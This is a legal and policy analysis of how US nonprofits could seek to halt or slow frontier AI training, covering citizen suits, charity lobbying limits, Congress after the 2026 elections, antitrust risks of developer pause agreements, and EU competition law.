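Even a strong law might achieve little if the officials in charge of it do nothing. American environmental statutes deal with this through citizen suits, which let private people and organisations sue a company for breaking the law. Under the Clean Water Act, a nonprofit goes through these steps:

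1. It notifies the polluter, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and normally waits 60 days.
2. If the EPA or the state is already pursuing the polluter diligently in court, the nonprofit cannot bring its own case, but it can join a federal one.
3. Otherwise it sues in federal court and proves that the polluter is breaking the law.
4. The judge can order the polluter to stop, impose penalties that go to the US Treasury, and make the polluter pay the nonprofit's lawyers.

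The nonprofit still needs standing, but it no longer has to find another legal rule to sue under or persuade a judge that the pollution is unreasonable.

A citizen suit can stop a very large project. In 1978, the Supreme Court barred the Tennessee Valley Authority from completing the Tellico Dam because its reservoir threatened to wipe out a small fish called the snail darter. Hiram Hill, a law student, and others had sued under the Endangered Species Act. The dam was nearly finished and had cost more than $100 million. The court held that Congress had already decided to put endangered species first, so a judge could not weigh the fish against the value of the dam. If Congress banned training runs above a certain size, a nonprofit could make the same argument against a company that cited the medical benefits of its next model. However, Congress exempted the dam in 1979, and the authority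 finished it.

A citizen-suit clause modeled on the Clean Water Act's would need some changes to work for AI. A large training run may take only a few months, so a 60-day wait before suing could use up much of the time available to stop it. The Clean Water Act waives the wait for some toxic discharges, and an AI law could do the same for illegal training runs. In *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the Clean Water Act does not let citizens sue over violations that are entirely in the past. An AI law with the same wording might not cover a training run that had already finished, so its drafters should also ban keeping or using an illegally trained model. Clean Water Act claimants can often prove their case with the pollution reports that companies have to file. To give claimants similar evidence, an AI law would have to make developers publish how much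 computation they use.

None of the three state laws has a citizen-suit clause. SB 53 lets a whistleblower sue an employer that retaliates, but such a suit protects the employee and does not stop the training. Neither the sponsors' announcement of the Sanders bill nor the main press accounts mention citizen suits. A House Democrat has proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Those suits require that someone has already been hurt, so they would not help a nonprofit that wants to prevent a disaster. Campaigners who want private parties to be able to enforce a halt will have to ask for that specifically.

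### What a charity may spend on lobbying

American tax law limits how much a charity can campaign for any of these bills. A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code pays no income tax on most of its revenue, and its donors can usually deduct their gifts. In return, the charity must not make lobbying a "substantial part" of what it does.

The tax code does not define how much lobbying is substantial. In 1955 a federal appeals court decided that less than 5% of an organisation's time and effort was not substantial. In 1974 another court found that an organisation that spent between about 16% and 21% of its budget on political activities had exceeded the limit, though it refused to rely on a percentage alone. A charity between those figures cannot be sure whether it is within the limit, and its volunteers' unpaid work may count towards its lobbying.

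Most charities can avoid this uncertainty by choosing the test in section 501(h), which they do by filing a short form with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Churches cannot use it, and private foundations have stricter rules of their own. The 501(h) test counts only money, including the salaries of staff for the time they spend lobbying, and sets the limit on a sliding scale:

| Annual spending on the charity's purposes | Lobbying limit |
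|---|---|
| Up to $500,000 | 20% |
| $500,000 to $1 million | $100,000 plus 15% of the amount over $500,000 |
| $1 million to $1.5 million | $175,000 plus 10% of the amount over $1 million |
| $1.5 million to $17 million | $225,000 plus 5% of the amount over $1.5 million |
| Over $17 million | $1 million |

A charity that spends $4 million a year is $2.5 million into the fourth band. Five per cent of that is $125,000, which added to the $225,000 from the first three bands lets it spend $350,000 on lobbying. It could spend the whole amount on talking to legislators, but no more than a quarter of the limit, $87,500, on appeals to the public, such as advertisements that ask people to call their legislators. The tax rules call these appeals grassroots lobbying.

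If the charity goes over either limit, it pays a 25% excise tax on the excess. If it spends $400,000 on lobbying, including $120,000 on appeals to the public, it is $50,000 over the main limit and $32,500 over the limit on appeals. The tax applies only to the larger excess, so it owes $12,500. A charity can afford that, but it loses its tax exemption if it normally exceeds either limit by more than half. The IRS judges this over a four-year period.

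Lobbying under section 501(h) covers less than many people expect. A charity lobbies directly when it gives its view on a specific bill or proposal to a legislator, a legislator's staff or an official who helps to shape legislation. Giving that view to the public counts only if the charity also encourages people to act, for example by giving them a senator's phone number. (Some mass advertising just before a vote on a well-known bill is an exception.) So a charity can publish an article calling for AI development to stop, and even support the Sanders bill in it, without the article counting toward its lobbying limit, provided it does not urge readers to contact Congress. It can also publish a balanced study that reaches a firm conclusion about a bill, or testify when a committee asks in writing for its advice.

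Campaigns for ballot measures count as direct lobbying because voters are acting as the legislature. This could matter to groups that want to limit data centres. Landes reports that about 45 data centre measures appeared on local ballots in November 2026 and about 33 restrictive ones passed, though voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

A treaty that needs the Senate's consent counts as legislation only once the president's representative begins negotiating it with other countries. A charity can therefore draft a treaty to halt AI and promote it to officials now without this counting toward its lobbying limit. Once negotiations start, asking senators to support the treaty would be lobbying.

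Litigation does not count as lobbying, no matter how much it costs. Asking an attorney general to investigate a company and commenting on an agency's proposed rules, such as those for the RAISE Act, do not count either. But a comment becomes lobbying if the charity uses it to ask officials to support a new bill.

The rule on elections is stricter. A charity may not support or oppose any candidate for public office, even once. A charity that does so can lose its tax exemption and has to pay a 10% tax on whatever it spent. After the November elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. A charity could quote and thank her, but it could not tell people to re-elect her.

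### Moving the campaign to a 501(c)(4)

A nonprofit that needs to do more can set up a social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4). This organisation can lobby without limit for its purpose, and it can support candidates as long as that is not its main activity. Its donors cannot deduct their gifts as charitable contributions, so raising money is usually harder.

Many advocacy groups run one organisation of each kind. Public Citizen, for instance, is a 501(c)(4) with a related charity, Public Citizen Foundation. With a partner like this, the $4 million charity could keep its research, lawsuits, public education and agency comments, and lobby up to its limit. The partner would pay for the rest of the lobbying, any large advertising campaign asking voters to call Congress, and all election work.

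The charity and its partner have to keep separate accounts, and the partner must pay its share of the cost of any staff and offices they both use. If the charity gives the partner money, it should restrict the grant to charitable work, because otherwise the IRS may treat the money as the charity's own lobbying or even as illegal election spending. A private foundation can support a charity that lobbies, but it generally cannot earmark its grant for lobbying.

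### Congress after the November elections

Campaigners for a halt have a better chance in the new Congress than in the old one. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, and will control both from January 2027 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The current Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, had said that "we cannot have a moratorium" because America would lose its edge over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat set to replace him, called for immediate action in line with what AI leaders were saying about "slowing things down" (WYSO, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026).

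People who want to slow AI down don't necessarily support a ban. The Sanders bill was still in committee after the elections and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Hawley's bill, which would set fines of at least $1 million a day for avoiding federal tests, went to committee in September 2025, and LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no later action.

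The FRONTIER Act probably has better prospects. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and let independent organisations check their work. The bill would also move the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level.

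Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". An emergency power limited to imminent catastrophes could perhaps stop a particular model, but people who think a dangerous model may give no warning would consider that very late to act.

By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict, and add audits and disclosure for AI that helps build its own successors. A nonprofit that wants a halt could ask her to add a power to stop such work, which would be a smaller change than creating a new department. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has already proposed letting the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky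 models.

Congress may restrict chip exports sooner. Johnson and Jeffries both support adding export restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Such restrictions would not stop American developers, but could weaken the argument that China would quickly overtake those developers if they paused.

Any law that President Trump opposes will be much harder to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so even if every Democrat voted for the bill, it would need four more votes. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which is 31 more than the Democrats have in the House and 11 more than they have in the Senate. A treaty also needs two-thirds of the Senate, and Trump would have to be willing to negotiate it.

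## Agreements and boycotts to slow development, and antitrust law

Developers could agree among themselves to slow down without a new law, and some of their leaders say they would slow down if their rivals did. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a June statement in which Anthropic expected to slow or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company that stops alone loses sales and may let a less careful rival take the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party has a reason to continue whatever the others do, although all would be better off stopping together.

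A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted to be able to slow down if necessary, but did not promise to do so. Leo Gao, a signatory who works at OpenAI, went further and wrote that developers must coordinate a slowdown to survive.

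*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes that each developer give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

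But he says that pacing does not mean an end to training, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI has argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must set the rules. A nonprofit that wants a halt can therefore find allies among the developers for slowing development, but probably not for stopping it.

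A nonprofit could bring the developers together, write a standard for them, or check that they follow it. One precedent is from biology, where a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, a private nonprofit, asked scientists in 1974 to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA. They largely complied until a conference the next year agreed on safety rules. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused. In Felstead's view, this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

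A nonprofit could try to remedy this by getting the developers to make binding promises to each other, but those promises would create antitrust risk because the developers, unlike the biologists, sell competing products.

### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts read this as banning only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must prove there was an agreement before the court considers whether it was reasonable. A signed contract is the easiest to prove, but an informal understanding is enough if the companies consciously committed to a common plan.

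A charity does not create an agreement by publishing a limit on AI development. For example, it could say that no developer should train a model with more than 10^27 operations until outside testers have found its previous model safe. This is an opinion, and every developer remains free to ignore it.

Developers may normally also then adopt the limit independently, even if they all make the same choice. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company could have had its own reasons for staying out, and the customers had alleged no facts that suggested an agreement. An AI developer has many reasons of its own to limit training, including the risk of lawsuits if a model escapes.

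Anthropic has already taken modest steps alone, for which it didn't need anyone else's consent. According to Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026), it has imposed a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

The way the charity asks developers to act could still turn their separate decisions into an agreement. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking each to impose the same restrictions on other cinemas. Each letter named all eight recipients. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court allowed the trial judge to infer an agreement without proof that they had spoken to each other. A charity takes a similar risk if it writes to five developers, tells each who else has received the letter, and explains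 that the plan works only if all five accept.

A developer can also face an antitrust case for announcing that it will stop if its rivals do. In 2010 the FTC accused the truck rental company U-Haul of inviting a competitor to raise prices, partly through remarks on a public call with investors. The FTC can act on such an invitation even if nobody accepts it. Anthropic's June statement has a similar form, but a case against it would be much harder to win because the statement was part of a public policy debate and had nothing to do with prices.

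### Agreeing at the charity's meeting

If the charity holds a meeting and all five developers promise each other to observe the limit, there is clearly an agreement, and a judge has to decide how to assess it.

Judges condemn a few kinds of agreement between competitors outright, or "per se", because they almost always harm customers. These are agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or produce less. In a per se case, the claimant doesn't have to prove harm, and the defendants can't justify the agreement by its benefits. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a promise to slow development as a restriction on output. If the agreement's only purpose is to restrict output, a court is unlikely to accept safety as a justification.

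Judges assess most other agreements under the "rule of reason". In its modern form, which the Supreme Court set out in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the test has three steps:

1. The claimant shows that the agreement substantially harms competition in a particular market. Customers of the five developers might say that they are paying the same price for older models.
2. The defendants show that the agreement also helps competition, for example by making customers willing to buy a product they would otherwise distrust.
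3. The claimant shows that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition, perhaps by sharing test results while each decided for itself when to train.

If the claimant fails at the third step, the judge may still weigh the benefits against the harm.

The developers would have some chance of being judged under the rule of reason, the more lenient test. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a limit on how many college football games could be televised. It called limits on output a classic per se offence, but applied the rule of reason because a sports league can't exist unless its members agree on some restrictions. It still struck down the limit. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe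 are lawful for a related reason. He relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which permits restrictions reasonably necessary to a larger, legitimate collaboration. If five companies build a shared testing programme, a short pause while the testers finish might qualify.

John Bergmayer, of the nonprofit Public Knowledge, told Clubic that the developers had limited their options by talking about slowing down. He said they could have emphasised common safety protocols, with fewer releases as a by-product. That is good legal advice, but it doesn't help a nonprofit whose purpose is to stop the training of more capable models, because the more openly it states that purpose, the more its agreement looks like a plain restriction on output.

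Enforcement creates a similar difficulty, because the notices, inspections and penalties that would make developers trust a joint pause would also help a claimant prove that they had agreed to it. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. There is little antitrust risk if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, but much more if they sign a contract with each other. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this more defensible, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

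A charity that acts as the auditor or host can be liable even if it sells no AI, because liability extends to anyone who knowingly joins an unlawful conspiracy. Successful private claimants can recover three times their losses, and each conspirator may owe the entire sum, usually with no right to make the others contribute. The Justice Department can also prosecute clear per se violations as crimes, with sentences of up to ten years for individuals, though it would be surprising if it started with a public safety agreement.

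In November 2024 Texas and other states sued the investment firms BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shares in coal companies to cut coal production. The states cited the firms' membership of climate groups as evidence of a common plan, and in August 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. AI users have already brought the proposed class action over an alleged slowdown, so a charity that convened the developers should at least expect a demand for its emails.

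### Safety as a defence

The developers' most natural defence is that the agreement protects the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society banned its members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, badly designed buildings that might collapse. The court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, so a defendant can't argue that competition in its own industry is too dangerous.

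That is close to what Amodei and the letter's signatories believe, which is that competition leads AI developers to build models faster than anyone can make them safe. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how developers could prove claims about their safety, cited the engineers' case as a warning. But it added that some joint work between competing laboratories can benefit consumers and is lawful with the right precautions.

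Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI is different. A client who hires a bad engineer can often choose a better one next time, but an AI catastrophe could kill people who never bought anything from the developers. A court might therefore be more lenient towards a monitored pause that starts only when a model fails a test. *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983), in which chiropractors sued over a boycott by doctors, also offers the developers a slim chance of a defence. A federal appeals court let the doctors' association defend itself by proving a genuine and reasonable concern for patients that it could not have addressed in a less restrictive way. The association eventually lost, and other courts have not widely adopted the defence. The developers could argue it more strongly than the doctors did, but relying on it would be risky.

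Some agreements about safety are easy to condemn because they make products worse. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers for agreeing to delay pollution-control devices, and the companies settled without a trial. The case shows that antitrust law can cover an agreement to hold back research. AI developers could distinguish their own agreement from the carmakers' because they would be holding back the dangerous product rather than the safeguard. Roger Alford, a law professor and former antitrust official, told Clubic that laboratories might face accusations if they agreed not to deploy safety measures.

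### Writing the limit as a product standard

The charity could present its limit as a technical standard instead of making a private deal. Industries depend on standards, and courts usually assess them under the rule of reason. But companies can also use a standard to shut out a rival, as the steel industry did in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988).

The National Fire Protection Association, a nonprofit, publishes a model electrical code that many American governments adopt as law. It considered approving plastic tubing for electrical wires at a time when the tubing was generally steel. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the plastic, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million, before tripling. The Supreme Court upheld the liability even though the steel companies had followed the association's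 rules, because they had packed a private body with the power to exclude a competitor.

The same could happen with a training limit. If Anthropic and OpenAI supplied most of the charity's experts, and those experts set the limit just above what the two companies planned to train, a smaller developer would have a strong complaint. The charity could be liable too. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a volunteer official used the society's name to suggest that a competitor's safety device for boilers was dangerous. The Supreme Court held the society responsible, even though the society had gained nothing.

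A charity can reduce this risk by opening the process to small developers and outside experts, publishing its reasons and offering an appeal. Under a 2004 law, courts judge a standards organisation that follows such procedures under the rule of reason, and it pays only single damages if it notifies the government in advance. These protections don't cover the companies that take part. The law also suits a standard for testing models much better than a limit on how much research competitors may do.

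### Asking Congress for the limit together

The developers would face much less antitrust risk if they jointly asked Congress to make the charity's limit law. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railways had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt long-distance lorry companies. The campaign was deceptive and meant to damage competitors, but the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to an attempt to influence the government. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) confirmed the rule, now known as the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, and a later case extended it to lawsuits and complaints to agencies. The doctrine therefore protects both the November plaintiffs and a developer that lobbies for a freeze because it is ahead.

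The doctrine does not protect sham petitions, which people file to harm others without caring about the result. In *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a lawsuit is a sham only if no reasonable litigant could expect to win and the claimant is using the process itself to hurt a competitor. A sincere suit for a freeze would be protected, even if it was ambitious. A company might lose protection if it paid a charity to file one hopeless complaint after another to waste a rival's time and money.

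The Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects asking for a law, but not a private agreement to act as if the law already existed. The developers can meet to draft a bill, and the charity can help within its lobbying limits. If the developers also promise each other to follow the bill's limits until Congress votes, that promise is a separate agreement that the doctrine doesn't protect. The steel companies argued that the doctrine covered them because they were influencing a code that governments would adopt, but they lost because the association that voted on the code was a private body.

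*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) rules out another tactic, in which competitors stop work together to press the government for something that benefits them financially. Lawyers in Washington, D.C., whom the city paid by the hour to defend poor people, refused new cases until it raised their fees. They said that better pay would improve their clients' defence, and the city gave in. The Supreme Court held that the lawyers had fixed prices, because they had stopped work together to get more money for themselves. Five developers that suspended training to press Congress for a law would have a more public-spirited demand. But if the law would also protect their lead over smaller companies, a claimant would compare them to the lawyers.

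### Customers and staff who refuse

The fifth way to use the charity's limit is to ask people not to buy from any company that exceeds it. Customers have more freedom than developers to act together, and the law generally protects a boycott with a political purpose.

In 1966 black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants to demand desegregation and jobs. The merchants sued and won $1.25 million in the state courts. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the US Supreme Court reversed that judgment because the Constitution protected the peaceful parts of the boycott. Boycotters could be liable for losses caused by violence, but not merely for belonging to the same movement as someone violent.

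In *Missouri v. National Organization for Women* (1980), a federal appeals court held that the Sherman Act did not cover a boycott intended to influence legislation, even though the boycott was meant to cause economic harm. The women's group had persuaded other organisations not to hold conventions in states that had not ratified the Equal Rights Amendment, and Missouri sued over the business its hotels and restaurants had lost.

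A charity's position would be strongest if it organised students, universities and other customers who gained nothing commercially, and combined the boycott with a demand for a law. How a court would rule is less clear if the charity demanded only that a company change its training plans, though the residents of Claiborne County made demands of the merchants as well as of officials. The charity should keep rival developers out of the campaign. If Google paid for a boycott of OpenAI, or if business customers used the boycott to get a discount, the case would look much more like the trial lawyers'. Companies that compete with each other should also decide separately whether to stop buying. A developer could still sue under other laws, for instance over interference with its contracts.

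Employees can also put pressure on a developer. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. Antitrust law rarely restricts such protests, because Congress has largely exempted workers who organise over their own jobs. The exemption is less reliable if employees work with a competing company to restrict what their employer sells.

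### How developers could get permission

Developers that want to agree on a limit to AI development can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before they start. They describe the plan and supply documents, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. A charity planning to convene the developers could make the request itself. Reviews usually take months, though in 2020 the department took only days to approve a joint effort by medical distributors to supply protective equipment. The letter doesn't bind state attorneys general or private claimants.

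Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in September that frontier laboratories with concerns "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He pointed to a 2014 statement by the department and the FTC that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. This is encouraging for developers that want to warn each other about escaped agents, but it offers little guidance on whether they may agree on when to train.

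There is also no current general guidance on collaboration between competitors. The two agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*. They asked for views on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July. In September Woodward said the department was considering guidance on AI safety. Felstead wants the department to explain when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason. Such guidance might persuade a judge, but private claimants could still sue.

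The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages if the partners notify the government. The Act would help developers that set up a shared safety laboratory. But it generally does not protect an agreement that restricts the partners' other research, as a training limit would.

Amodei wants the government to grant a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, says the company needs no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the talks Lehane described were about safety work and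 apparently not about a joint slowdown.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is suspicious of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He told an audience in Washington that they were asking for barriers against new competitors (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, also objects to a few companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. These critics have a point, because a pause at today's frontier would protect the leaders from competition, as would the freeze that the four nonprofits want. A nonprofit that supports an exemption should therefore insist that it expire after a fixed time, cover only a specified limit and give smaller developers a say.

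The main exemption proposal in Congress is much narrower. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, want to let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, their proposal had become part of the annual defence bill by September. Congress was still discussing that bill on 1 December. The reported terms would not let developers agree to stop training.

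The government could also lead the agreement itself, but merely encouraging one would not protect the companies from antitrust claims. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that officials could not grant immunity by tacitly approving it. Under the Defense Production Act, however, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence, and companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence to antitrust claims. The government has used this power to increase supplies, such as medical equipment during the pandemic, so using it to restrict AI would be new and probably controversial.

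A binding statute would carry less antitrust risk than an agreement, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with anyone. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes Amodei calling regulation of every American frontier company the most effective way to control the pace of development. His November outline includes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help improve the next, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself.

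If the four nonprofits suing in California reach a joint settlement in which five competitors promise each other to stop training, that settlement could itself be an unlawful agreement. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court held that drug companies could violate antitrust law by settling a patent case on terms that delayed a cheaper product. The nonprofits would do better to negotiate separately with each company, or to ask the judge to impose an order after finding that the companies broke the law.

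### European competition law

The text of European law is stricter. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its examples include agreements to "limit or control" technical development. It also covers looser coordination, such as exchanging confidential plans in a way that makes rivals' next moves easier to predict. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and it can act against an agreement made in California if the effects reach Europe.

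In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The companies had not fixed prices, but the Commission found that their agreement to restrict technical development broke competition law. As in the American pollution case, though, the companies had held back a safeguard.

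European law also gives developers a clearer chance to justify such an agreement. An agreement that restricts competition is lawful if it improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Safer models might count as technical progress, and consumers would share in the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe. But the developers would struggle to prove how likely the catastrophe was, or that nothing milder than a joint pause would prevent it.

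*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) analyses proposals for cooperation between AI companies, mainly under European law. One is the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a rival that is close to AGI. Keeping that promise could remove a major competitor from the market. Hua and Belfield think companies can make many kinds of cooperation lawful by designing them carefully, for instance by limiting what information they exchange. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) takes a similar approach to American law. Felstead fears that legal uncertainty will deter even beneficial cooperation. A nonprofit can help by collecting incident reports and test results from each developer separately, and publishing what the public needs to know without passing one company's training plans to another.

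## The case against stopping development by private legal action

Opponents of a court-ordered halt include the AI companies, the Trump administration and some people who fear an AI catastrophe. Many of their objections would apply even if the nonprofits were right about the danger. They argue that judges should not make the decision, that the Constitution and federal policy are obstacles to a halt, and that other developers would continue their work.

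### Whether a judge should decide

In *Hunt v. OpenAI*, Hawaii lawyer Tamlyn Hunt asked a federal court to bar OpenAI's products from the state until the company added comprehensive safety measures. OpenAI replied that the court could not resolve his complaints "without subjectively balancing competing society-wide policy interests", according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). OpenAI also invoked the political question doctrine, under which federal courts refuse to decide matters that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president, or that no legal standard can settle. MLex's *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025) quotes the company's argument that the doctrine rules out "general policy grievances".

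This argument is strongest against a freeze. A judge would have to weigh possible cures, jobs and military advantage against a chance of disaster on which experts disagree widely, and would hear only from the parties and whoever filed a brief. Congress can hear from anyone, exempt medical research, pay for inspectors and change the rules a year later if they work badly. Opponents can also cite the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026), which announced that 26 attorneys general from both parties wanted Congress to regulate AI development immediately, though their request for a new law doesn't mean that judges should ignore existing ones.

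Some sceptics don't trust legislatures with the question either. Hindustan Times quotes Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, who fears that states are "legislating from the hip" because nobody yet understands what the technology is doing to society. Her concern is a reason for everyone to go slowly, so it doesn't favour Congress over the courts.

Courts in climate cases have disagreed about whether judges should decide such disputes. In 2007 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed California's nuisance suit against six carmakers over global warming because he saw no legal standard for deciding how much carbon dioxide was too much. Two years later, a federal appeals court in New York let a similar case against power companies go ahead as an ordinary nuisance claim. The Supreme Court ended that case in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), but only because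 Congress had already authorized the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases. Congress has not given any agency the job of approving frontier models, so nonprofits can argue that nobody will oversee these models if judges stay out.

Hunt replied to OpenAI that Hawaii's courts had "already established the exact legal framework" for his case, according to MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025). One of his main examples was a 2024 settlement in which Hawaii's transport department agreed with a group of young people to cut emissions. The example was weak because a settlement sets no precedent, and this one bound the government, not a private company.

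There are better examples of courts acting without waiting for Congress. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), the Supreme Court agreed to restrain smelters in Tennessee whose fumes were killing trees across the border in Georgia, and it later capped the sulphur that one of them could release. In 2024, Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who later presided over Musk's trial, let school districts pursue part of their nuisance claims against social media companies (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). But judges find it much easier to weigh a harm they can see, and in these cases the trees were already dying and the school districts said they were already paying for the harm to their pupils.

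In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case for lack of standing and did not decide the political question. The four nonprofits are in a state court, where the federal doctrine does not apply, but they will probably face a similar argument. California judges can decline to hear UCL claims that would make them do a regulator's work or settle complex economic policy. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), for example, an appeals court let a judge refuse to determine whether nursing homes had enough staff, because that job belonged to the state health department. This rule is a serious threat to the nonprofits because it covers injunctions, the remedy they want. They can again answer that there is no AI regulator to defer to.

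### Whether training a model is speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and a judge's order counts as government action even if a private nonprofit asked for it. AI companies may therefore argue that training or releasing a model is a form of expression.

The best-known precedent for First Amendment protection of code is *Bernstein v. Department of State*. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The government treated it as a weapon and told him he needed a licence to publish it. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment protected Snuffle's source code, the version that programmers write and read, and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The ruling did not cover object code, the version that a computer runs. The court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case,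 but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place, so *Bernstein* is not binding.

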